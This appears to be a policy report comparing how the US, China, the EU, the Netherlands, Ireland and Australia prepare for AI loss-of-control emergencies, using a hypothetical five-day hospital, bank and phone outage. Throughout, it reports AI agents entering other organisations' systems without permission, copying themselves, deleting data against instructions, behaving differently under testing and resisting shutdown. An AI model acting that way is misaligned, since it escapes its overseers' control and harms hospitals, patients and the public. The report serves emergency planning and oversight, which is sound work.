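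*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a July 2025 RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the gaps. It defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This definition is looser than the international one, which is an advantage for early warning because officials would want to hear about an AI agent in a hospital network before it had done any damage.

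| Stage | Main gaps | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | No agreement on which abilities or warning signs matter, and models may behave differently in tests | A shared definition, better benchmarks and tracking of computing resources |
| Escalation | No clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response | Company protocols and regular exercises, possible mandatory reporting, and protection for whistleblowers |
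| Containment | Ordinary cyber defences may not be enough, and may come too late | Fast, flexible containment measures, more research and better security for the models themselves |

Openly released models make detection harder still, because anyone can modify and run them with little oversight.

The escalation gap is probably the easiest for a government to close, since it needs a decision more than a technical advance. The 2011 thresholds would be a poor model, because the agents may already have spread by the time an incident causes one death or $100 million in losses. A threshold based on the agents' behaviour would trigger a response sooner. For example, the government could require developers to call a named duty officer whenever they find their agents inside another organisation's systems without permission. The Institute for Security and Technology's incident scale could serve the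 same purpose if the government attached an action to each level.

Such a rule would produce false alarms, and companies might stop looking for incidents they would have to report. Exercises would help with the first problem by teaching officials which calls need an immediate response and which can wait. The whistleblower protection that Somani and colleagues suggest would help a little with the second.

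Containment is harder. Somani and colleagues think containment measures may fail if an AI system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it, so the response depends heavily on the other two stages. Gruetzemacher complains that research on loss of control has focused almost entirely on prevention and alignment. If so, emergency planners may have few tested containment methods to use.

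The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists loss of control among the potential consequences of advanced AI (CNAS, 2025). It concludes that there is too much uncertainty for anything but a nimble approach, with better-informed policymakers and a speedy response. This is sensible but incomplete, because a speedy response still depends on someone knowing in advance whom to call.

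### What the White House has adopted

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is mainly about winning a technological race, but it has a short part on incident response. It recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with industry to include AI in the standards, frameworks and equipment that incident response teams use. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency should revise its response playbooks to cover AI, so that an agency's security chief consults its chief AI officer during an incident. The plan also encourages agencies to share information about weaknesses in AI systems.

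These practical steps build on existing teams and treat an AI incident as a kind of cyber incident. They do not mention loss of control, and none of them covers who would direct a developer or decide to disconnect a hospital. A revised playbook would help a federal agency with an AI agent in its own network, but it would do less for a bank or a phone company.

On 4 October, after the incidents of summer 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) names three other leaders: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that the group will reach out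 to critical infrastructure providers, AI companies, consumers and religious organisations.

The name is misleading because "Super Intelligence" now covers any AI in many official US documents, whereas British campaigners use the term for systems that far exceed human abilities. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that five days earlier Trump had signed an order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in those documents.

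The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the federal government should play, so its report is due around the beginning of February 2027. Under its charter, the group will review how the government learns of AI-related breaches, hacks and other incidents, then recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. Townhall's account of the review also includes "other system failures", which could well cover loss of control.

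This review is the closest the executive branch has publicly come to addressing the escalation gap that Somani and colleagues described. But none of the published descriptions names loss of control or assigns it to an agency, and none of the four leaders runs DHS or FEMA, which would look after the public in a disaster. Because the group is restricted to existing authorities, it may find that a power is missing and be unable to propose a new one, though it might be able to do so in its wider advice on the government's role.

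Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and that leading the race would help the country deal with the risks, particularly from its adversaries. The argument has some force for misuse by a hostile state but is weaker for loss of control, because the country with the most capable systems is also the most likely to lose control of one. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused the most serious incidents of 2026, are both American. The leading country might have more time to be careful, but only if it chose to use its lead that way.

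Townhall, a conservative site, argues that claims about imminent rogue-AI attacks are often based more on science fiction than on the technology. The limited harm so far supports some scepticism about a near-term catastrophe, but it is a weaker reason to have no plan, because OpenAI was slow to notice what its own agents had done.

American planning also matters abroad, because other governments would struggle to enforce an order against a developer in California. If the US government had an agreed way to make a company cut off its agents at short notice, the UK government could start its response to the five-day scenario by phoning US officials to ask them to use it.

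### Bills in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. The programme would test for dangers including loss of control, which the bill defines broadly enough to include a system that merely breaks its operators' rules. An agent that deleted a database against instructions would therefore count, though Apollo Research would call that a deviation.

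The bill was still a proposal when Trump announced Clayton's group. If it passed, one department would have a clear duty to look for loss of control, which no department appears to have now. That duty would mostly apply before an emergency. The department's tests might show which systems were likely to resist being shut down, which emergency planners would want to know, but somebody else would still have to write the emergency plan.

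*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), a Delphi study published in March, asked 24 US-based specialists about a range of legal and policy measures. They thought comprehensive federal measures unlikely within five to ten years. They answered before the summer's incidents, which may have changed some minds, but the administration prefers voluntary agreements and existing powers, so there is little reason to expect a much faster timetable.

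## China: AI security incidents in the national emergency plan

China put AI into its national emergency plan in February 2025, more than a year before the agent incidents that prompted the British and American reviews. The plan mentions AI once, in a long list of things officials must monitor. It does not list AI incidents as a type of emergency or name an agency to lead the response to one. But its general rules would apply to a sudden loss of control, and some of them address problems that Britain and the United States have not resolved.

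### One Plan, Three Systems

Chinese officials call their emergency system "One Plan, Three Systems". The plan is a set of plans, from the national one down to those of companies and local organisations. The three systems are the bodies that take command, the procedures they follow and the laws that give them their powers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) dates the arrangement to the early 2000s.

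China's main law on emergencies is the Emergency Response Law (*中华人民共和国突发事件应对法*), which the National People's Congress revised in June 2024. It defines an emergency as an event that happens suddenly, causes or could cause serious harm to society, and requires emergency measures. A slow handover of decisions to machines would not count, because it is not sudden. The law divides emergency work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response, and recovery.

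It also sorts emergencies into four classes. The examples below come from the current national plan, which the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued jointly. Xinhua, the state news agency, published what it calls the plan's main contents in *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*.

| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Natural disasters | Floods, earthquakes, forest fires |
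| Accidents | Factory and transport accidents, nuclear accidents, cyber security incidents |
| Public health | Epidemics, mass poisoning, animal disease |
| Social safety | Crime, terrorism, financial emergencies |

The first three classes have four levels of severity: ordinary, fairly serious, major and especially major. The level depends on factors such as how severe and widespread the harm to society is. The State Council, or a department it chooses, sets the thresholds. The levels do not reflect likelihood, which British officials score separately for each risk in their register.

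An emergency's level determines who commands the response. In principle, a county handles an ordinary emergency, a city handles a fairly serious one, and a province handles the top two levels. If an emergency crosses boundaries, the governments concerned act together or the authority above them takes over. The national leadership makes decisions on especially major emergencies and can set up a central command.

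In the five-day scenario, with AI agents loose in hospital networks, each hospital would probably see only a local computer fault at first, one that a county could handle. To prevent delays, the plan requires officials to report immediately any event that might become major, even if it does not yet meet the threshold. RAND's researchers found that the United States has no clear threshold for escalating an AI incident. The Chinese rule partly avoids that problem, but it still depends on somebody recognising that a few locked accounts could turn into a national emergency.

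### Where AI appears in the plan

The plan's term is *rengong zhineng anquan*, usually translated as "AI security". *Anquan* can mean either safety or security, so the term can cover both attacks on AI systems and accidents those systems cause. It comes last in the list of things to monitor, after earthquakes, infectious disease, plant pests, food safety, unusual financial activity and network data security. Departments must share what they find, look for early signs of an emergency, and suggest warnings and countermeasures.

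| Part of the plan | What it provides | Does it name AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Types of emergency | Cyber, network data and information security incidents count as accidents | No |
| Hazard surveys | Local authorities assess and register dangerous sites, epidemics and biosecurity risks | No |
| Monitoring | Departments look for early signs of an emergency | Yes |
| Lead agencies | The Cyberspace Administration coordinates the response to cyber, network data and information security incidents | No |
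| Specialised plans | The departments concerned write them | No |
| Exercises | Departments that lead the writing of plans must hold regular exercises | No |

Only the monitoring duty follows directly from the mention of AI. The rest is inference, though some of it is quite safe. The lists of accidents and of hazards to survey both end with "and so on", so officials could include AI without changing the text. The Cyberspace Administration, China's main regulator of the internet and AI, would be the obvious lead agency because the agents would be inside computer networks. The National Health Commission would handle the medical side. Under the plan, officials are to deal with overlapping emergencies together.

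The Chinese classes suit the five-day scenario better than the British and American ones, which depend more on whether anyone meant harm. The Chinese plan puts cyber security incidents among accidents, so officials could classify the scenario without knowing anyone's intentions. If a person had released the agents deliberately, the police might lead the response instead, because crime and terrorism belong to the social safety class.

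Zhang and colleagues write that China "classifies AI security incidents alongside natural and national disasters", and infer from the plan that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. The monitoring list is weak support for this, since it also includes plant pests and the movement of people. Their better evidence is from April 2025, when President Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that China should establish systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. His aim was for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, a goal that covers much more than preventing catastrophes.

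Some Chinese readers of the new plan were more interested in AI as a tool for emergency management. *人工智能赋能应急管理体系和能力，筑牢国家安全发展防线* (2025), from the Peking University Institute of Urban Governance, discusses how AI could help officials carry out the plan, which calls for better digital warning and command systems.

### The TC260 framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework discusses loss of control much more directly. TC260, the committee that writes China's cyber security standards, published it in 2024 with CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, and they updated it in September 2025. The framework is voluntary guidance.

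*Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a China Daily article, quotes a passage about future AI systems that suddenly become much more intelligent, acquire resources, copy themselves and seek power, "creating risks of vying with humanity for control". The passage clearly describes the active form of loss of control. The update to the framework also made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles.

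The countermeasures are fairly general. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that an appendix calls for human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. The framework also suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Such a switch would be most useful in the first minutes of an incident and much less useful once the agents had copied a model to machines without one.

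The framework also uses "loss of control" to describe the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. This is a concern about misuse, because terrorists could learn about these weapons from an AI system. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese writing. The glossary says the phrase can mean either that a system does not work as rules require or people intend, or that people can no longer manage it. The first meaning would include a chatbot that ignores an instruction, so a department monitoring for loss of control would need to know which meaning its superiors intended.

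SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes another addition, a scale of five risk levels from low to extremely serious. The level depends on where and how widely people use an AI system and how intelligent it is. The scale is for deciding how closely to supervise a system before anything goes wrong, whereas the emergency plan's four levels measure the harm from an event. A system at the highest risk level could therefore still cause only an ordinary emergency.

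The clearest connection between the framework and the emergency plan is the Cyberspace Administration, which guided work on the framework and coordinates the response to cyber incidents under the plan. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* translates the official announcement of the update, which calls the framework a technical document. The announcement mentions China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic programme, but not the emergency plan.

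TC260 has come closer to emergency planning in a separate guide, issued the same month, for companies that offer generative AI services. The guide uses the four phases of the Emergency Response Law and has its own four levels of severity. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the guide has ten categories of incident, including content security breaches, data leaks and cyber attacks. Severity depends partly on how important the affected services and data are and on the business losses.

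Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) reports that the guide also covers cyber attacks, although that title suggests a narrower focus on content control. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guide recommends automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. This might catch an agent planning a break-in from the company's own servers, but it would not catch a copy running somewhere else.

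Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. TC260 published a draft list of the standards it needed only four months after the first framework. By October 2025, officials had finished standards that included rules for labelling AI-generated content. But standards on loss of control could take longer, because China has so far made binding AI rules mainly to control political content.

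### A proposal for frontier safety policies

In a paper that first appeared in November 2025, Zhang and colleagues argue that China should require AI developers to prepare for emergencies before releasing a model. They rely mainly on frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits to specific precautions if its models reach certain levels of ability. For example, a developer might promise to keep a model off the internet if tests showed that it could copy itself to other machines.

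Companies already have to register many public AI services with regulators and pass a security assessment. A standard from April 2025 lists 31 risks for them to check, in areas such as content, discrimination and reliability. Under the proposal, regulators would approve a model only if its developer also had a frontier safety policy and the model passed tests for dangerous capabilities. The policy would have to set several thresholds above the model's current abilities, so that the developer would decide what to do before the model reached them.

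The idea has some precedent in China. An early draft of the standard told developers to pay attention to AI that might copy itself, write malicious software or help make biological and chemical weapons. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has also developed tests that regulators could use.

The paper covers all four phases of the Emergency Response Law. For the later phases, it suggests having cloud companies look for signs that an AI system is copying itself, cutting off the system's access to hardware, and investigating incidents without blaming staff. But Zhang and colleagues compare their main interest to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. The proposal gives little guidance on, for example, how a hospital could treat patients while its computers were down.

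The approval stage may also come too late. Regulators would check a model before public release, but most of the serious agent incidents of 2026 happened while developers were testing models. Thresholds that also applied to testing and internal use would address this better. The paper suggests restricting internal access to critically dangerous models, but only as part of an emergency response.

Compliance is another problem. None of the three Chinese companies that had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks had done so when the paper was written. A survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. Western companies have also backed away from commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues use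 that example to argue for legal requirements, and it supports their argument.

### OpenClaw and other developments in 2026

Chinese regulators gained some experience in handling AI agent risks early in 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread quickly through technology companies and local governments. CNCERT warned that the agent could misinterpret a user's instructions and delete emails or important production data. The industry ministry warned of unauthorised actions through its vulnerability database. Regulators restricted the agent's use at state-owned companies and government agencies. An industry alliance told organisations to watch for abnormal behaviour and shut it down immediately.

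The emergency plan's monitoring duty calls for roughly this sequence, with early signs leading to warnings and countermeasures. However, Zhang and colleagues draw only a parallel with emergency response, and their account does not show that officials were acting under the plan. The dangers were also mild, no worse than a deviation on Apollo Research's scale.

Other work was more preparatory. In January TC260 asked for comments on its *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a general guide to the security of AI applications. Its drafters include CNCERT and data centres belonging to the emergency and health authorities, so organisations that might have to cooperate in an AI emergency are at least writing guidance together.

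The Standardization Administration of China's *应急预案情景构建方法* (2025), a national standard on building scenarios for emergency plans, came into force on 1 July. It has chapters on choosing and developing a scenario, working out the emergency tasks, analysing capabilities and revising the plan. British officials do much the same when they test their response capabilities against the worst cases in their risk register. It is unclear whether any Chinese department has applied the method to AI, written a specialised AI plan or held an exercise for one.

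The difficulty has some official recognition. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from CAICT, a government-affiliated research institute, describes AI security defences as still exploratory and traditional management methods as hard to adapt.

### Assigning duties without a scenario

The Chinese plan is not a risk register, and its closer British equivalent is the Amber Book, the general crisis manual. It would therefore be unfair to criticise the plan for having no likelihood scores for AI incidents, since it has none for floods either. Chinese officials may also have AI scenarios that they do not publish.

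Still, the plan shows that a government can give officials duties on AI without first settling how likely an emergency is or how bad it could get. Chinese departments have had a duty to monitor AI since February 2025.

The plan also allows officials to act before any harm occurs. When an accident becomes more likely, they can issue a warning and, where the law permits, suspend business or production. British ministers would find it harder to use emergency regulations at that stage. Early action matters a great deal with AI agents, because disconnecting one data centre is much easier than searching thousands of machines. However, officials could shut down a useful service because of a false alarm.

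Another rule directs officials to step up the response decisively for unlikely, high-risk and extreme events. But it applies only once an emergency has begun, so it does not require anyone to buy backup phones or train hospital staff beforehand.

That preparation is hard without a scenario. A hospital manager needs to know whether to plan for five days without computers or a month, and a phone company needs to know which systems it might have to rebuild. The national plan makes officials accountable if they fail to revise required plans or hold exercises, but this has little force for AI unless a department has to write an AI plan.

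Even the monitoring duty is vague. A department told to monitor AI security has to choose its own warning signs, whereas seismologists know which instruments to watch. The Cyberspace Administration has spent years controlling online content, so it might well look for harmful content first and miss an agent quietly changing settings in a hospital network. It could use the new scenario standard to identify other warning signs, starting with repairs at a hospital that keep coming undone.

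## The European Union, the Netherlands and Ireland

The European Union requires its member states to assess the disasters they might face, and its AI rules deal with loss of control, but the two sets of rules are barely connected. A country can report to the European Commission on floods and nuclear accidents without considering AI, and emergency planners may never see a developer's assessment of whether people might lose control of its models.

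### What member states have to assess

The duty to assess disasters comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 1313/2013/EU* (2013), the legal basis for the Union Civil Protection Mechanism. A country that cannot cope with a disaster can use the Mechanism to ask others for help, such as firefighting planes or medical teams. Ten countries outside the EU also take part, including Norway, Türkiye and Ukraine.

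Each country must assess its risks and its ability to manage them, either nationally or region by region, and must keep developing its plans. Every three years it gives the Commission a summary, according to a Commission report on EU Monitor. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the summary concentrates on "key risks", and countries can volunteer for a peer review of their ability to manage them. Countries must also describe their main measures to prevent and prepare for key risks that cross borders and, where appropriate, unlikely risks with a high impact.

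AI loss of control would fit both descriptions only if a country first decided that it was a key risk. The next summaries are due at the end of 2026, so governments have had a few months to take account of the summer's agent incidents.

Past summaries suggest that most countries will concentrate on risks other than AI loss of control. The European Commission's *Advancing risk management and resilience-building in Europe* (2025) lists the risks that countries report most often: floods, extreme weather, nuclear and radiological accidents, drought, and human or animal disease. Reports of environmental and chemical risks have increased significantly since 2015, and reports of transport risks have risen fastest since 2020. Countries are also paying more attention to cyber attacks and failures of critical infrastructure.

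Most countries still assess one risk at a time. That is adequate for many river floods, but AI agents in shared networks could disrupt hospitals, payments and phones at the same time. More than a third of countries now use some form of foresight to identify risks. The Commission names Belgium, Ireland and the Netherlands as countries that include horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of important developments, in their assessments. These three may be among the European governments more likely to notice AI loss of control early.

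### The EU's ten disaster scenarios

The Commission has also written its own scenarios, with help from national experts and researchers. It began the project in 2023 and produced ten plausible worst cases, each with effects across borders and sectors. They are a nuclear accident, extreme winter weather with a cyber component, a heatwave, an energy crisis, a pandemic, an armed conflict, a terrorist attack, a tsunami, water pollution and a volcanic eruption.

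None of the ten scenarios is about AI. The winter weather scenario is probably the closest to the five-day scenario, in which AI agents disrupt hospitals, a bank and a phone company, because it is the only one with a cyber component in its title. The Commission keeps the scenarios' contents secret because they are sensitive, so outsiders cannot tell what disrupts the computers or for how long.

The Commission uses the scenarios to set targets for the equipment and teams that the Mechanism should have ready. Some of these belong to rescEU, an EU-funded reserve that includes firefighting planes, medical supplies, shelters and energy equipment. The Commission has considered adding teams to repair infrastructure and telecommunications. Repair teams and a field hospital would be useful in the five-day scenario, but nothing in the reserve is meant for finding AI agents or shutting them down.

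Mutual aid also works best when a disaster spares most of the countries in the scheme. Sweden can send planes to a forest fire in Greece when it doesn't need them at home. If the agents spread through a software company with customers in twenty countries, each government might want to keep its specialists at home. A scenario would help officials decide in advance how to share specialists.

The Commission says it may add new scenarios as risks change, so it could write one on AI without a new law.

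### The Preparedness Union Strategy

In March 2025 the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief set out a much broader plan, the *European Preparedness Union Strategy* (2025). They said that EU crisis management was mostly reactive and that nobody had an integrated assessment of risks, threats and how one can set off another. The first of their 30 key actions was to produce such an assessment, covering every sector and hazard and drawing on science, satellite data, national assessments, information from businesses and intelligence from member states.

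Neither the strategy nor the European Commission's *Annex to the Joint Communication on the European Preparedness Union Strategy* (2025) mentions AI. The annex lists 63 actions, from adding preparedness to school curricula to setting up a European Space Shield. The strategy covers all hazards without having to name each one, and it aims to manage threats "independently of their nature or origin", which would include an AI system that nobody controls. But the officials who compile the assessment will have to choose its subjects, and the strategy gives them no particular reason to include AI loss of control.

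The annex gave 2026 as the date for the assessment, and the Commission repeated the date in September 2025. No public version appears to have come out by November 2026. The European Commission's *EU Preparedness Conference* (2026), a report on a meeting held a year after the strategy, gives no update on the assessment and does not mention AI. The assessment may exist unpublished, because the Commission promised only to present it "when relevant" to the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments meet.

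Two other documents have similar subjects, but neither appears to be the promised assessment. PreventionWeb's *Analysis of risks Europe is facing* describes a study meant to give the strategy a scientific basis. The study covers 47 risks, including emerging risks and unlikely ones with a high impact. The Council of the European Union's *The Threats and Challenges We Face* (2026), dated 9 July, is about the EU's strategic environment. A policy brief by CSDS (2026), a research centre in Brussels, explains that the Council's document follows up a promise of more frequent threat assessments after the Strategic Compass, the EU's 2022 security and defence plan. The 20-page document is available online, whereas the EU released its 2021 predecessor only as a four-page memo.

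Other parts of the strategy have moved faster. On 3 November the Commission issued guidelines on helping people look after themselves for the first 72 hours of an emergency (EUbusiness, *EU issues guidelines on how Europeans can prepare for a crisis*, 2026). Household supplies would help people whose bank cards had stopped working, but the disruption in the five-day scenario lasts two days longer than the period the guidelines cover. The Commission also recommended that countries test whether their contact points for the Mechanism can keep working through a disruption. Their ability to do so would matter a great deal if AI agents had disabled the phones and email a government needed to ask for help. The guidelines and the recommendation are non-binding.

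### The code of practice for AI developers

The EU deals with loss of control in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code names loss of control as one of four systemic risks, meaning risks that could do harm on a large scale across the EU. The other three are cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies that sign the code agree to assess whether their most capable models pose these risks, decide what level of risk is acceptable, and apply safeguards.

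Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act, the law behind it, requires every developer of such models to assess systemic risks in some way. A company that signs might promise, for example, to test whether a model tries to escape its restrictions. The code makes developers responsible for the risk, but it does not require a health ministry to find out how long hospitals could manage if a model did escape. The government still has no scenario, score or plan for the risk.

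Incident reporting is the closest connection between developers and emergency planners. Under the AI Act, developers of these models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to health. Disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is "serious and irreversible".

The requirement that disruption be irreversible is hard to apply to bounded loss of control, in which people eventually regain control. In the five-day scenario, engineers restore every system within three weeks. A developer's lawyers could argue on the first day that the disruption was reversible and that nobody had yet been harmed. The code partly closes this gap by asking signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying itself out of the company's computers.

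The code's deadlines are also longer than the 24 hours in Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with two days for a first report on disrupted infrastructure and five for a cyber security breach. Each period starts only when the developer learns that its model is involved, and OpenAI was slow to learn this about its agents at Hugging Face.

It is unclear how a report would get from the AI Office to the people who organise disaster relief. The AI Office and the Emergency Response Coordination Centre, which runs the Mechanism day and night, are both part of the Commission, so an official could call the Centre. But the strategy and its annex do not set up a link between the two. At national level, the body that supervises AI is often a market or digital regulator with little experience of emergencies.

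Civil-protection authorities would probably hear about the effects from hospitals within hours, while the developer's report might arrive days later at a different office. Someone would have to notice that both reports concerned the same event.

The Commission could improve this at little cost by adding the AI Office's incident reports to the strategy's crisis dashboard, which brings together alert systems from different sectors. Officials could then compare those reports with reports of hospital and telephone outages. A larger platform for sharing information during emergencies is due in 2027.

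Companies may be reluctant to share what they know. Participants at the March 2026 conference observed that businesses are often the first to detect a disruption in their supply chains, but worry about confidentiality, liability and losing an advantage over competitors. They wanted trusted forums where companies could share sensitive information. AI developers have the same worries, and they also hold the best evidence of what their agents have done.

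### The Netherlands: six national interests

The Dutch method starts with six national security interests, and analysts assess how much a scenario would harm each one. The table applies these interests to the five-day scenario.

| Interest | Harm in the five-day scenario |
|---|---|
| Territorial security | AI agents inside hospital, bank and phone networks |
| Physical security | 120 deaths and 600 other casualties |
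| Economic security | A £3 billion loss |
| Ecological security | Probably none |
| Social and political stability | Patchy phones, failed payments and delayed treatment |
| International legal order | Probably little |

A break-in to computer networks can count under territorial security (the first row) even though nobody has crossed a border. The Dutch security services discuss hackers' use of AI under that heading.

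Analysts then assign the scenario to one of five likelihood classes, from very unlikely to very likely, and one of five impact classes: limited, substantial, serious, very serious or catastrophic. The resulting diagram is much like the British matrix.

The national coordinator for counterterrorism and security (NCTV) commissioned the Dutch government-wide risk analysis, the *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), from the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, a network of seven organisations. They include the public health institute, the research organisation TNO, the Clingendael institute for international relations, and the civilian and military intelligence services. A standing network of analysts can probably assess a subject that several ministries share, or that none of them wants, more easily than the British system of departmental owners can.

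In June 2026 the Dutch government's *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026) confirmed that the 2022 analysis and the 2023–2029 security strategy based on it remain the framework for the whole government. The analysis predates AI agents like those in the 2026 incidents. The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid's *Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2024* (2024) builds on the 2022 findings and describes the main developments since then, to help officials adjust how they carry out the strategy.

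The main Dutch treatment of AI is a separate document, *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* (2024), in which the intelligence services AIVD and MIVD and the NCTV analyse how AI affects each of the six interests. The justice minister sent it to parliament on 9 December 2024 with a covering letter, the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security's *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2024). The analysis's title means roughly "Heightened threats in a world full of artificial intelligence", which suggests the same view as that of British and American officials, that AI mainly makes existing dangers worse.

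The headings under territorial and economic security fit that view. They cover the use of AI in war, hackers' use of language models, and dependence on large technology companies and on countries that supply AI. The two headings on dependence are relevant to loss of control, although they don't describe it, because Dutch ministers, like British ones, might be unable to make a foreign developer shut down its agents.

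An analysis organised by national interest could be a good basis for a loss-of-control scenario, since it already sorts the harms into the categories that Dutch analysts score. Someone would still have to describe a particular event and assign it likelihood and impact classes. It is unclear whether the network has done this for an AI system acting outside human control.

### Ireland: two assessments with one name

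Ireland has two documents called the National Risk Assessment, one for government strategy and the other for emergency planning. The OECD compares them in its case study of the country.

| | Overview of Strategic Risks | National Risk Assessment for Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Department | Taoiseach (prime minister) | Defence |
| Frequency | Almost every year from 2014 to 2024 | Three-year cycle |
| Main use | Government strategy and policy | Emergency planning |
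| AI | Listed as a technological risk | Unclear whether it has an entry |

The Irish Government's *National Risk Assessment 2024* (2024) is the latest strategic edition. It lists "Artificial Intelligence and other advanced technologies" alongside energy security, digital exclusion, cyber security, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It has no separate heading for loss of control.

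Ireland's strategic list includes both emergencies, such as armed conflict and extreme weather, and lasting problems, such as housing and migration. It puts pandemics and antimicrobial resistance under one heading, whereas the UK puts pandemics in its risk register and antimicrobial resistance in its analysis of chronic risks. An Irish official could therefore discuss both sudden and gradual loss of control in the AI entry, without having to classify AI as an emergency or a lasting problem.

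However, a place on the list does not lead directly to an emergency plan. A scenario would have to be in the defence department's assessment to affect what hospitals and emergency services prepare for. That assessment also follows the same three-year cycle as the EU's, so an AI scenario in it could easily be included in Ireland's summary for the Commission.

The Irish Times' *Government has not published risk assessment since 2024 despite rising global tensions* (2026) reported in March that the government had decided not to produce a strategic assessment for 2025 or 2026. A critic quoted in the article found it hard to understand why ministers would neglect the assessment at such a time. The decision leaves the strategic entry on AI about two years older than the agent incidents. It also removes the public consultation that usually came before each edition, where someone could have proposed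 adding loss of control.

Ireland has more reason than most countries to plan for hospitals losing their computers. In May 2021 criminals attacked its public health service with ransomware, and the service shut down its computer systems nationwide. Staff went back to paper and cancelled many appointments. That experience would be useful in the five-day scenario, because patients would need much the same care as in 2021.

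It would be less useful for ending the emergency. Within about a week, the criminals gave Ireland the key to unlock its files, though repairs took months. With AI agents that nobody controls, there might be no one to hand over a key.

### An expert comparison from Australia

None of the governments discussed so far has published a national register with a scored loss-of-control scenario. The closest substitute is an assessment of several AI risks by experts outside government in Australia. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* reports that the assessment used the UK's national assessment as its benchmark because Australia has none of its own.

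On that comparison, loss of control was similar to a pandemic in both likelihood and consequence. Other AI risks were closer to attacks on critical infrastructure or large attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All the AI risks ranked above more traditional ones, such as terrorist attacks on public transport. Between 78% and 93% of the experts, depending on the risk, considered the Australian government's measures inadequate.

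The result for loss of control agrees with the Delphi study of 272 experts, though both may share the weakness of relying on specialists in AI risk. In a government assessment, people who work on floods, terrorism and disease would see such estimates and could question whether the comparison was fair. Australia would first have to create an assessment, but it could include an AI scenario from the beginning.
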